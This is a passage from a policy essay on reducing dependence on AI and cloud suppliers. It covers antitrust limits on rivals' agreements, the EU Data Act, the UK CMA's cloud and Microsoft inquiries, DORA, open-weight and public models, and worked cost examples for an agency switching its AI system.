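Members of these coalitions face the same temptation to defect as the firms in a pact. If most publishers hold out for a high price, one that sells separately can make a quick deal. AI companies may also have copied the material already, and Vincent and colleagues accept that producers would need to stop companies from getting it without permission.

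A strong coalition of publishers might make its members richer but leave the AI industry more concentrated, because the largest AI companies could afford expensive data more easily than the developers of open models could.

### When rivals may agree

Competition law limits all of these agreements. American law generally forbids competitors to fix prices or restrict output together, and a good motive is usually no defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. European law is somewhat more flexible because it can allow an agreement with wider benefits if consumers receive a fair share of them.

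An agreement to automate less could therefore be risky even if every firm wanted it. Regulators would have good reason to be suspicious, because the joint optimum in the layoff model is the same rate of automation that a cartel would choose. Firms could describe such an agreement as restraint, but RealPage's customers could have said the same of their arrangement.

American law lets employees bargain jointly through unions, and it generally protects the terms that employers accept together in those negotiations. Studios can therefore agree with writers on limits to AI that might break antitrust law if the studios agreed on them among themselves, without the union. Freelance journalists and publishers usually lack this protection because the law treats them as separate businesses. Vincent and colleagues want competition authorities to create "safe harbor" rules that would let freelancers and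 publishers bargain jointly, and note that American states may be able to authorise such bargaining themselves.

Competitors can also ask a legislature to restrict all of them, because American courts generally protect lobbying even when its aim is to reduce competition. Ten insurers that would risk breaking antitrust law by agreeing among themselves to keep their human reviewers could lawfully campaign for a statute that required insurers to keep them.

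## Making AI suppliers replaceable

A law requiring every insurer to keep its human reviewers would help the reviewers, but the insurers might still all depend on one supplier's software. Resource dependence theory suggests three ways to reduce that supplier's power. Customers can find more alternatives, governments can limit what the supplier may do to its customers, and customers can reduce their need for the software.

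The bank in the earlier example would lose $5 million by leaving its AI supplier: $1 million because the best rival system is worse, and $4 million in switching costs. If better preparation cut the switching costs to $1.5 million, the bank would lose only $2.5 million. A rival system as good as the current one would then reduce the loss to $1.5 million. A rule against sudden price rises would limit how much the supplier could gain from the bank's cost of leaving, though it wouldn't reduce that cost. If every supplier failed or raised its prices at the same time, the bank would need staff who could still do the work themselves.

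### Moving from one cloud to another

The broadest law on changing supplier is the EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025. It covers services that give customers on-demand access to shared computing resources, including most cloud computing and much subscription software. When a customer leaves, the old provider must help with the move and hand over the customer's data in a machine-readable format, as Mondaq explains. Providers may charge for the switch until 12 January 2027. After that, they may charge only "proportionate" penalties when a customer ends a fixed contract early.

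The Act doesn't clearly define that word, and a lot of money could depend on the definition. For example, a customer with two years left on a contract at $200,000 a month still owes $4.8 million, so a 25% penalty would cost $1.2 million. The law firm Greenberg Traurig adds that it's unclear which other charges will survive January 2027, or how much a provider must do to give a departing customer "functional equivalence", meaning roughly the same basic functions at the new provider.

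The European Commission proposed loosening the Act in November 2025. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, says the proposal would exempt custom-made services, other than basic infrastructure, from most of the switching rules if the customer signed before 12 September 2025. The ban on charges would still apply. The proposal was still under negotiation in June 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). The exemption could cover some of the AI systems that are hardest to leave, because suppliers often adapt those systems to a single customer.

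Banning transfer charges probably won't persuade many customers to move. According to TechRound, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, says most of its customers already pay nothing to transfer data because the first 100 gigabytes each month are free. The larger obstacles are technical. Cloud providers offer similar services with different features and connections, so customers who switch have to rebuild their software and retrain their staff. *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that OVHcloud, a smaller provider, called technical barriers the most important obstacle to switching.

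That comment comes from an inquiry by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which found in July 2025 that customers very rarely switch clouds. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on their cloud services. Instead, the CMA's board accepted voluntary changes in March 2026. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists them:

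- Customers who want to switch get at least 180 days in which they pay no fee for moving their data out.
- Customers who use several clouds pay less to move data between them.
- Both companies will connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.
- Both will give customers and competitors a clear way to ask for technical information and features that help different clouds work together.

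The Stack reports that Kip Meek, who chaired the inquiry, called this approach sensible and pragmatic, while Simon Hansford of the rival provider Civo warned that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce. The CMA can still start a formal investigation, so the companies have some reason to keep their commitments. In October 2026 the CMA said the companies could do more. A month later, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026), it began asking developers about two technical obstacles to switching providers: the tools that control who may use which systems, and Kubernetes, which runs software across many computers. The CMA also expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching, at least to some degree.

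The EU may impose binding rules on AWS and Microsoft's Azure under its Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. In June, the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) gave the preliminary view that both should be gatekeepers, partly because their AI tools had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". ITHome's *路透社：亚马逊 / 微软最赚钱的云业务在欧洲恐将列入“守门人”，面临最严监管* cites a Reuters report of 2 December, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission had finished investigating and planned to designate both. The sources expected a decision within weeks, and the companies would then have six months to comply.

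ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks ‘deterring European investment and innovation’* reports AWS's objection that the Data Act already regulates cloud computing and that more rules could discourage investment. The Data Act and the Digital Markets Act do overlap on switching. The Commission is also separately investigating whether the Digital Markets Act's existing duties work for cloud computing. Designation might change little until that investigation ends, which should be by about May 2027.

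### Having a second model ready

An organisation can reduce its switching costs by keeping a second supplier's model ready. To do this, it stores its instructions, examples and corrections in its own files, connects to both models through a gateway, and regularly runs them on the same test cases. Park's models responded quite differently to the same wording, so prompts don't transfer perfectly. The test cases are more useful than the prompts because they show which instructions need rewriting before anyone relies on the second model.

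Suppose an organisation spends $200,000 a year on being ready to switch AI suppliers. If its main supplier cut it off, it would lose $500,000, compared with $6 million if it were unprepared. With a 5% chance of a cutoff each year, preparation saves an average of 0.05 × $5.5 million, or $275,000 a year, which is more than it costs. With a 2% chance it saves only $110,000, and a sensible manager might not bother. But customers who pay for a second supplier also help to keep that supplier in business for everyone else, which is a good reason for governments to require important public services to have one.

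Signing contracts with several suppliers isn't enough to make each one replaceable. In July 2025 the US Department of War signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yet when its dispute with Anthropic began, news reports described Claude as the only one of their models running on its classified networks. The department still had to deploy the other suppliers' models there before they could replace Claude.

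Cheap introductory offers can help agencies try several suppliers. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year of access to their products for $1. The price may rise once an agency relies on one of them. A buyer that wants protection from outages has to check that its two suppliers don't run on the same cloud.

### Open-weight and public models

Open-weight models offer a protection that a second supplier cannot, because nobody can withdraw a copy that the customer has already downloaded. The customer can also retrain the model, which gives it some control over priorities that a supplier would otherwise set. But running a model is often expensive for a small organisation. If an agency uses 2 billion tokens a month, a hosted model at $3 per million tokens costs it $6,000 a month. Renting enough computers to run an open-weight model, and paying part of an engineer's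 salary, might cost $25,000 a month.

At ten times the volume, the hosted model would cost $60,000 and the agency might save money by running its own. A smaller agency could keep a tested copy in storage and rent computers only in an emergency, or pay one of the many companies that host open models. In each case, the agency would still depend on cloud or chip companies. The developer could also stop publishing new versions, and the agency's copy would slowly become outdated.

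Governments could develop their own models. Switzerland's two federal technology institutes and its national supercomputing centre released the model Apertus in September 2025, along with its weights, training methods and details of its data. It did well against other fully open models but was well behind the best commercial ones. The Netherlands gave €13.5 million to GPT-NL, a Dutch-language model. By comparison, training a new version of a leading model costs billions of dollars, according to *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, an essay by Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks.

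A public model can be useful without being the best one. If it could do 90% of an agency's work adequately, it would limit what suppliers could charge for that work, though not for the other 10%. It would also give the government more influence over everyone who relied on it, so citizens would need some way to prevent officials from changing the model for political reasons.

### Limiting what suppliers may do

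If customers can't easily leave a supplier, a regulator can restrict how the supplier treats them. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is moving towards this for Microsoft's business software, which includes Windows, Office and database and security products. On 16 October 2026 it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status across this whole group of products, and its deadline for a final decision is 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026).

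The proposal covers Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, although Microsoft argues that Copilot is a separate layer. More than twice as many British organisations use the Microsoft 365 version of Copilot as use any alternative, according to *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes. The CMA is considering rules that would give rival AI tools the same access to Office functions as Copilot and make those tools sufficiently visible to users. It may also require Microsoft to sell its software on fair and non-discriminatory terms whichever cloud the customer uses, because its inquiry found that Microsoft charged AWS and Google much higher wholesale prices than it charged its own cloud customers.

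These rules would help an employer replace Copilot with a rival's AI, but both the employer and the rival would still need Office.

A duty to supply rivals on equal terms needs someone to enforce it. A recent American settlement outside AI shows what enforcement can involve. When the advertising group Publicis agreed to buy LiveRamp, which connects advertisers' data, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) worried that Publicis might deny or degrade competitors' access to LiveRamp's services. Under a proposed order, the companies would have to supply those services on fair and non-discriminatory terms for five years and keep customers' confidential information behind firewalls. An independent auditor would monitor them, as Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Competition Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports.

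An auditor of an AI supplier could send the same requests through a rival's account and the supplier's own product, then compare the speed, quality and price of the answers. But equal prices can still be unfair. Suppose a model costs $2 to run and the supplier charges everyone $10, including its own product division. If the supplier sells its product for $9, it still makes $7 before other costs, because the $10 its division pays stays within the company. A rival that pays $10 would lose money at that price. A regulator would therefore have to judge whether the $10 charge is itself reasonable, which is difficult when costs fall as quickly as they have in AI.

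Under a duty to supply, suppliers would also need the right to refuse some customers, such as those who use a model to attack computer networks. A regulator would then have to decide whether a supplier's reason for refusing, such as OpenAI's distrust of Cursor's new owner, was genuine, perhaps while the customer's business was failing.

Separating cloud companies from model developers would remove the incentive to discriminate. The US Congress tried something similar in 1906, when it banned railways from transporting most goods that they produced themselves. Three years later, the Supreme Court left a large gap in the rule by allowing a railway to carry coal from a company in which it only owned shares. A similar rule for cloud companies would have to cover shareholdings, because these companies own shares in the leading developers as well as building models themselves. In January 2025, FTC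 staff warned that partnerships between cloud companies and developers could make it harder for the developers to change clouds, and could give the cloud companies sensitive information.

Legislators or courts would have to force cloud companies to separate from AI developers. Cloud companies have paid for much of the computing that developers need, so banning them from owning shares in developers might leave fewer developers able to compete with the largest ones. Firewalls and equal-access rules would disrupt less, but cloud companies would still have an incentive to favor the developers they partly own. Neither approach would reduce dependence on chip manufacturers in Taiwan.

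### Supervising suppliers that banks depend on

Financial regulators already supervise some technology suppliers directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to assess whether they rely too heavily on one supplier, and to have tested exit plans for services that support important functions. It also lets the EU's financial authorities designate "critical" suppliers. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

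The authorities can inspect these suppliers and recommend changes. A supplier that blocks an inspection risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily turnover, for up to six months. For a company with AWS's 2025 sales of $128.7 billion, that would be at most about $3.5 million a day. But the recommendations aren't binding. If a supplier ignores them, national regulators can eventually order banks to stop using it. That threat is credible only if the banks could manage without the supplier, so supervision works better alongside measures that make suppliers replaceable.

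The UK's version took effect on 1 January 2025 and lets regulators set and enforce rules for suppliers that the Treasury designates. By January 2026 the Treasury had designated none, and a parliamentary committee urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Macfarlanes' *Portfolio Company Briefing* (2026) reports that, outside finance, a bill extending British cyber security rules to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT had reached its final parliamentary stages by December.

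Most of these rules were drafted with cloud computing in mind, so they apply to AI models only in part:

| Rule | Position in late 2026 | Does it reach AI models? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act | In force, with the ban on switching charges starting on 12 January 2027 | Probably, if a supplier hosts the model as a cloud service, but customers have no right to the weights |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Gatekeeper decision on AWS and Azure expected soon | Only as part of a cloud service, since models aren't a category of their own |
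| UK cloud measures | Voluntary, with the CMA still gathering evidence | Barely, though they include standards for connecting AI agents |
| UK action on Microsoft's software | Final decision due by 13 February 2027 | Yes, for Copilot |
| EU DORA | In force since January 2025 | Yes, when a financial firm uses one as a service |
| UK critical suppliers regime | In force, but with no designations by January 2026 | Yes, if the Treasury designates the supplier |

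### Practising without the system

Customers can also depend less on every supplier by keeping the ability to work without AI. They need staff who still know how to do the work, records that people can read without the software, and a plan for which cases to handle first.

Suppose a case takes one hour with AI and two hours without. If staff handle 5% of cases by hand, 100 cases take 105 hours instead of 100, so a department of 100 people needs five more. That is a moderate increase in staff to keep everyone in practice, but regulators might have to require manual work at every firm, as they do fire drills, so that no firm gains an advantage by skipping it.

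An untested plan is worth little, so an organisation could switch the AI system off for a day without warning and measure how many urgent cases its staff complete. If they complete only a third, managers can work out how many extra people they would need to hire or borrow. Such tests don't help much once the organisation has dismissed most of the people who used to do the work.

### How an agency could leave an embedded system

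Suppose that a public agency uses one company's AI system to handle 40,000 applications for housing support a month. The system reads the documents, sorts the applications and drafts decisions for caseworkers. It costs $200,000 a month, and a rival offers a similar system for $150,000. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The agency could leave in six steps:

1. Staff list everything the system does, including any sorting rules that nobody at the agency wrote. Otherwise, the agency might copy the visible functions and lose an important check, or keep a rule it never chose.
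2. The agency collects its records, including the corrections that caseworkers made and their reasons. US federal guidance has told agencies since October 2025 to protect the portability of data and models in new AI contracts, but an older contract may not cover corrections, and the agency might have to pay for them.
3. Senior caseworkers decide 2,000 past applications again without seeing what the system recommended. Using the old decisions would be cheaper, but the rival system would then score well by repeating the old one's mistakes.
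4. The rival system assesses the same applications, then runs alongside the old one on live cases without affecting any decisions.
5. The agency moves 5% of its cases to the new system, then 25%, then the rest. It keeps the old system running until it is sure that it won't need to go back.
6. The agency saves a readable archive for appeals, ends the old contract and removes the supplier's access to its data.

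The test needs a fairly large number of cases. Suppose the old system is wrong in 4% of cases and the new one in 6%, a difference of two percentage points. With 2,000 cases, the standard error of that difference is about 0.7 points, treating the two systems' mistakes as independent, so the agency would very probably notice that the new system is worse. With 200 cases, the standard error is about 2.2 points, and the agency could easily miss the difference.

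The following table compares what leaving costs an agency that has never planned for it with what it costs one that already has test cases and keeps its connections simple:

| | Unprepared agency | Prepared agency |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the new system | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Paying for both systems | $900,000 (six months) | $300,000 (two months) |
| Deciding the test cases | $120,000 | Already done |
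| Training 300 caseworkers for two days | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Total | $2,260,000 | $840,000 |

The new system saves $50,000 a month, so the unprepared agency needs almost four years to recover its costs, while the prepared one needs about 17 months. The prepared agency might not have to switch suppliers, because its current supplier has good reason to match the rival's price.

A ban on transfer charges would hardly affect this decision, because moving 20 terabytes at nine cents a gigabyte costs $1,800, less than 0.1% of the unprepared agency's total cost.

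### Where one agency can't leave alone

The agency could still fail at the fifth step if it exchanges cases with other agencies through the supplier's system. Courts might use the system to send it eviction orders, and the tax office might use it to confirm applicants' incomes. If those agencies stay on the system, the housing agency must either keep paying for a connection to it or have staff copy information by hand.

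Suppose 12 agencies share the system, each would save $1 million by leaving, and a shared replacement for the connections would cost $6 million. An agency that built it alone would lose $5 million. If six agencies split the cost, they would break even, and if all 12 did, each would gain $500,000. But if latecomers can use the new connections for free, every agency does best by waiting for others to build them. A central department could solve this by paying the $6 million, requiring all 12 agencies to use the new connections, and setting a date for the change.

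Office software is much easier to replace than a system that helps make decisions, yet German public bodies have had mixed results in leaving Microsoft. Munich moved about 15,000 computers from Windows to Linux, a free alternative, over roughly a decade, but in 2017 its council voted to go back. One complaint was that staff had trouble exchanging documents with outside organisations that used Microsoft's formats.

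Schleswig-Holstein has instead tried to move its whole state administration off Microsoft Office. By late 2025 it said that nearly 80% of workplaces outside the tax offices had switched to LibreOffice, a free alternative. It expected to save more than €15 million a year in licence fees and to spend €9 million on the change in 2026. These are the state's own figures, and they may leave out the time staff lost while learning the new programs. Still, they suggest that a government can recover the costs of switching quickly when its departments move together.

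### Is wider access safe?

Making suppliers easier to replace could also make AI more dangerous. A supplier can close the account of anyone who misuses a hosted model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, and users can train away its safeguards. A more capable open-weight model might help criminals attack computer networks or make biological weapons. Easy switching also lets customers leave a careful supplier for one that refuses fewer requests.

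Konwinski takes these dangers seriously, but argues that it is also risky to let a few companies decide who may use the most advanced AI and for what. His example is a policy under which Anthropic could secretly make Claude's answers worse for users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism. Customers who depend on a supplier may not notice such a change, and may be unable to leave if they do. Regularly testing the model on the same cases could help them detect one.

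He also argues that more researchers should be able to study advanced AI, since medicine, aviation and engineering became safer when outsiders could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. This is a good argument for letting outsiders examine models, but a weaker one for letting anyone download them, because medicine and aviation also strictly regulate who may sell a drug or fly a plane.

For most organisations, safety and easy switching don't conflict much. An agency that sorts housing applications can use a model that is much less capable than the leading ones and can't design a virus. The agency's own records and test cases also give criminals no new abilities. The conflict is harder to resolve for customers that need the most capable models.

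Konwinski proposes a research commons that would give researchers from many institutions access to advanced models and enough computing power to work on them. It would need money from governments, philanthropists and companies, and he accepts that it couldn't match the largest companies' budgets. It would still need gatekeepers to decide which researchers to admit, though perhaps more accountable ones, and he doesn't explain who they would be. It would also help researchers much more than the banks and agencies that buy AI.

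Another approach is to assume that dangerous abilities will eventually spread and to prepare for them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that society should build defences in the time between the first model gaining a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. But if open-weight models trail the best ones by only about three months, there is little time to repair vulnerable software, let alone prepare for a new disease.

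Governments could also require a developer to license its most capable model to several independent hosting companies, without publishing the weights. The hosts would all follow the same rules against misuse, but the developer couldn't order them to cut off a lawful customer. Customers could choose between hosts, though they would still rely on the developer for new versions. Each extra copy would be another target for thieves. If five hosts each independently had a 1% chance a year of having the weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 4.9%.
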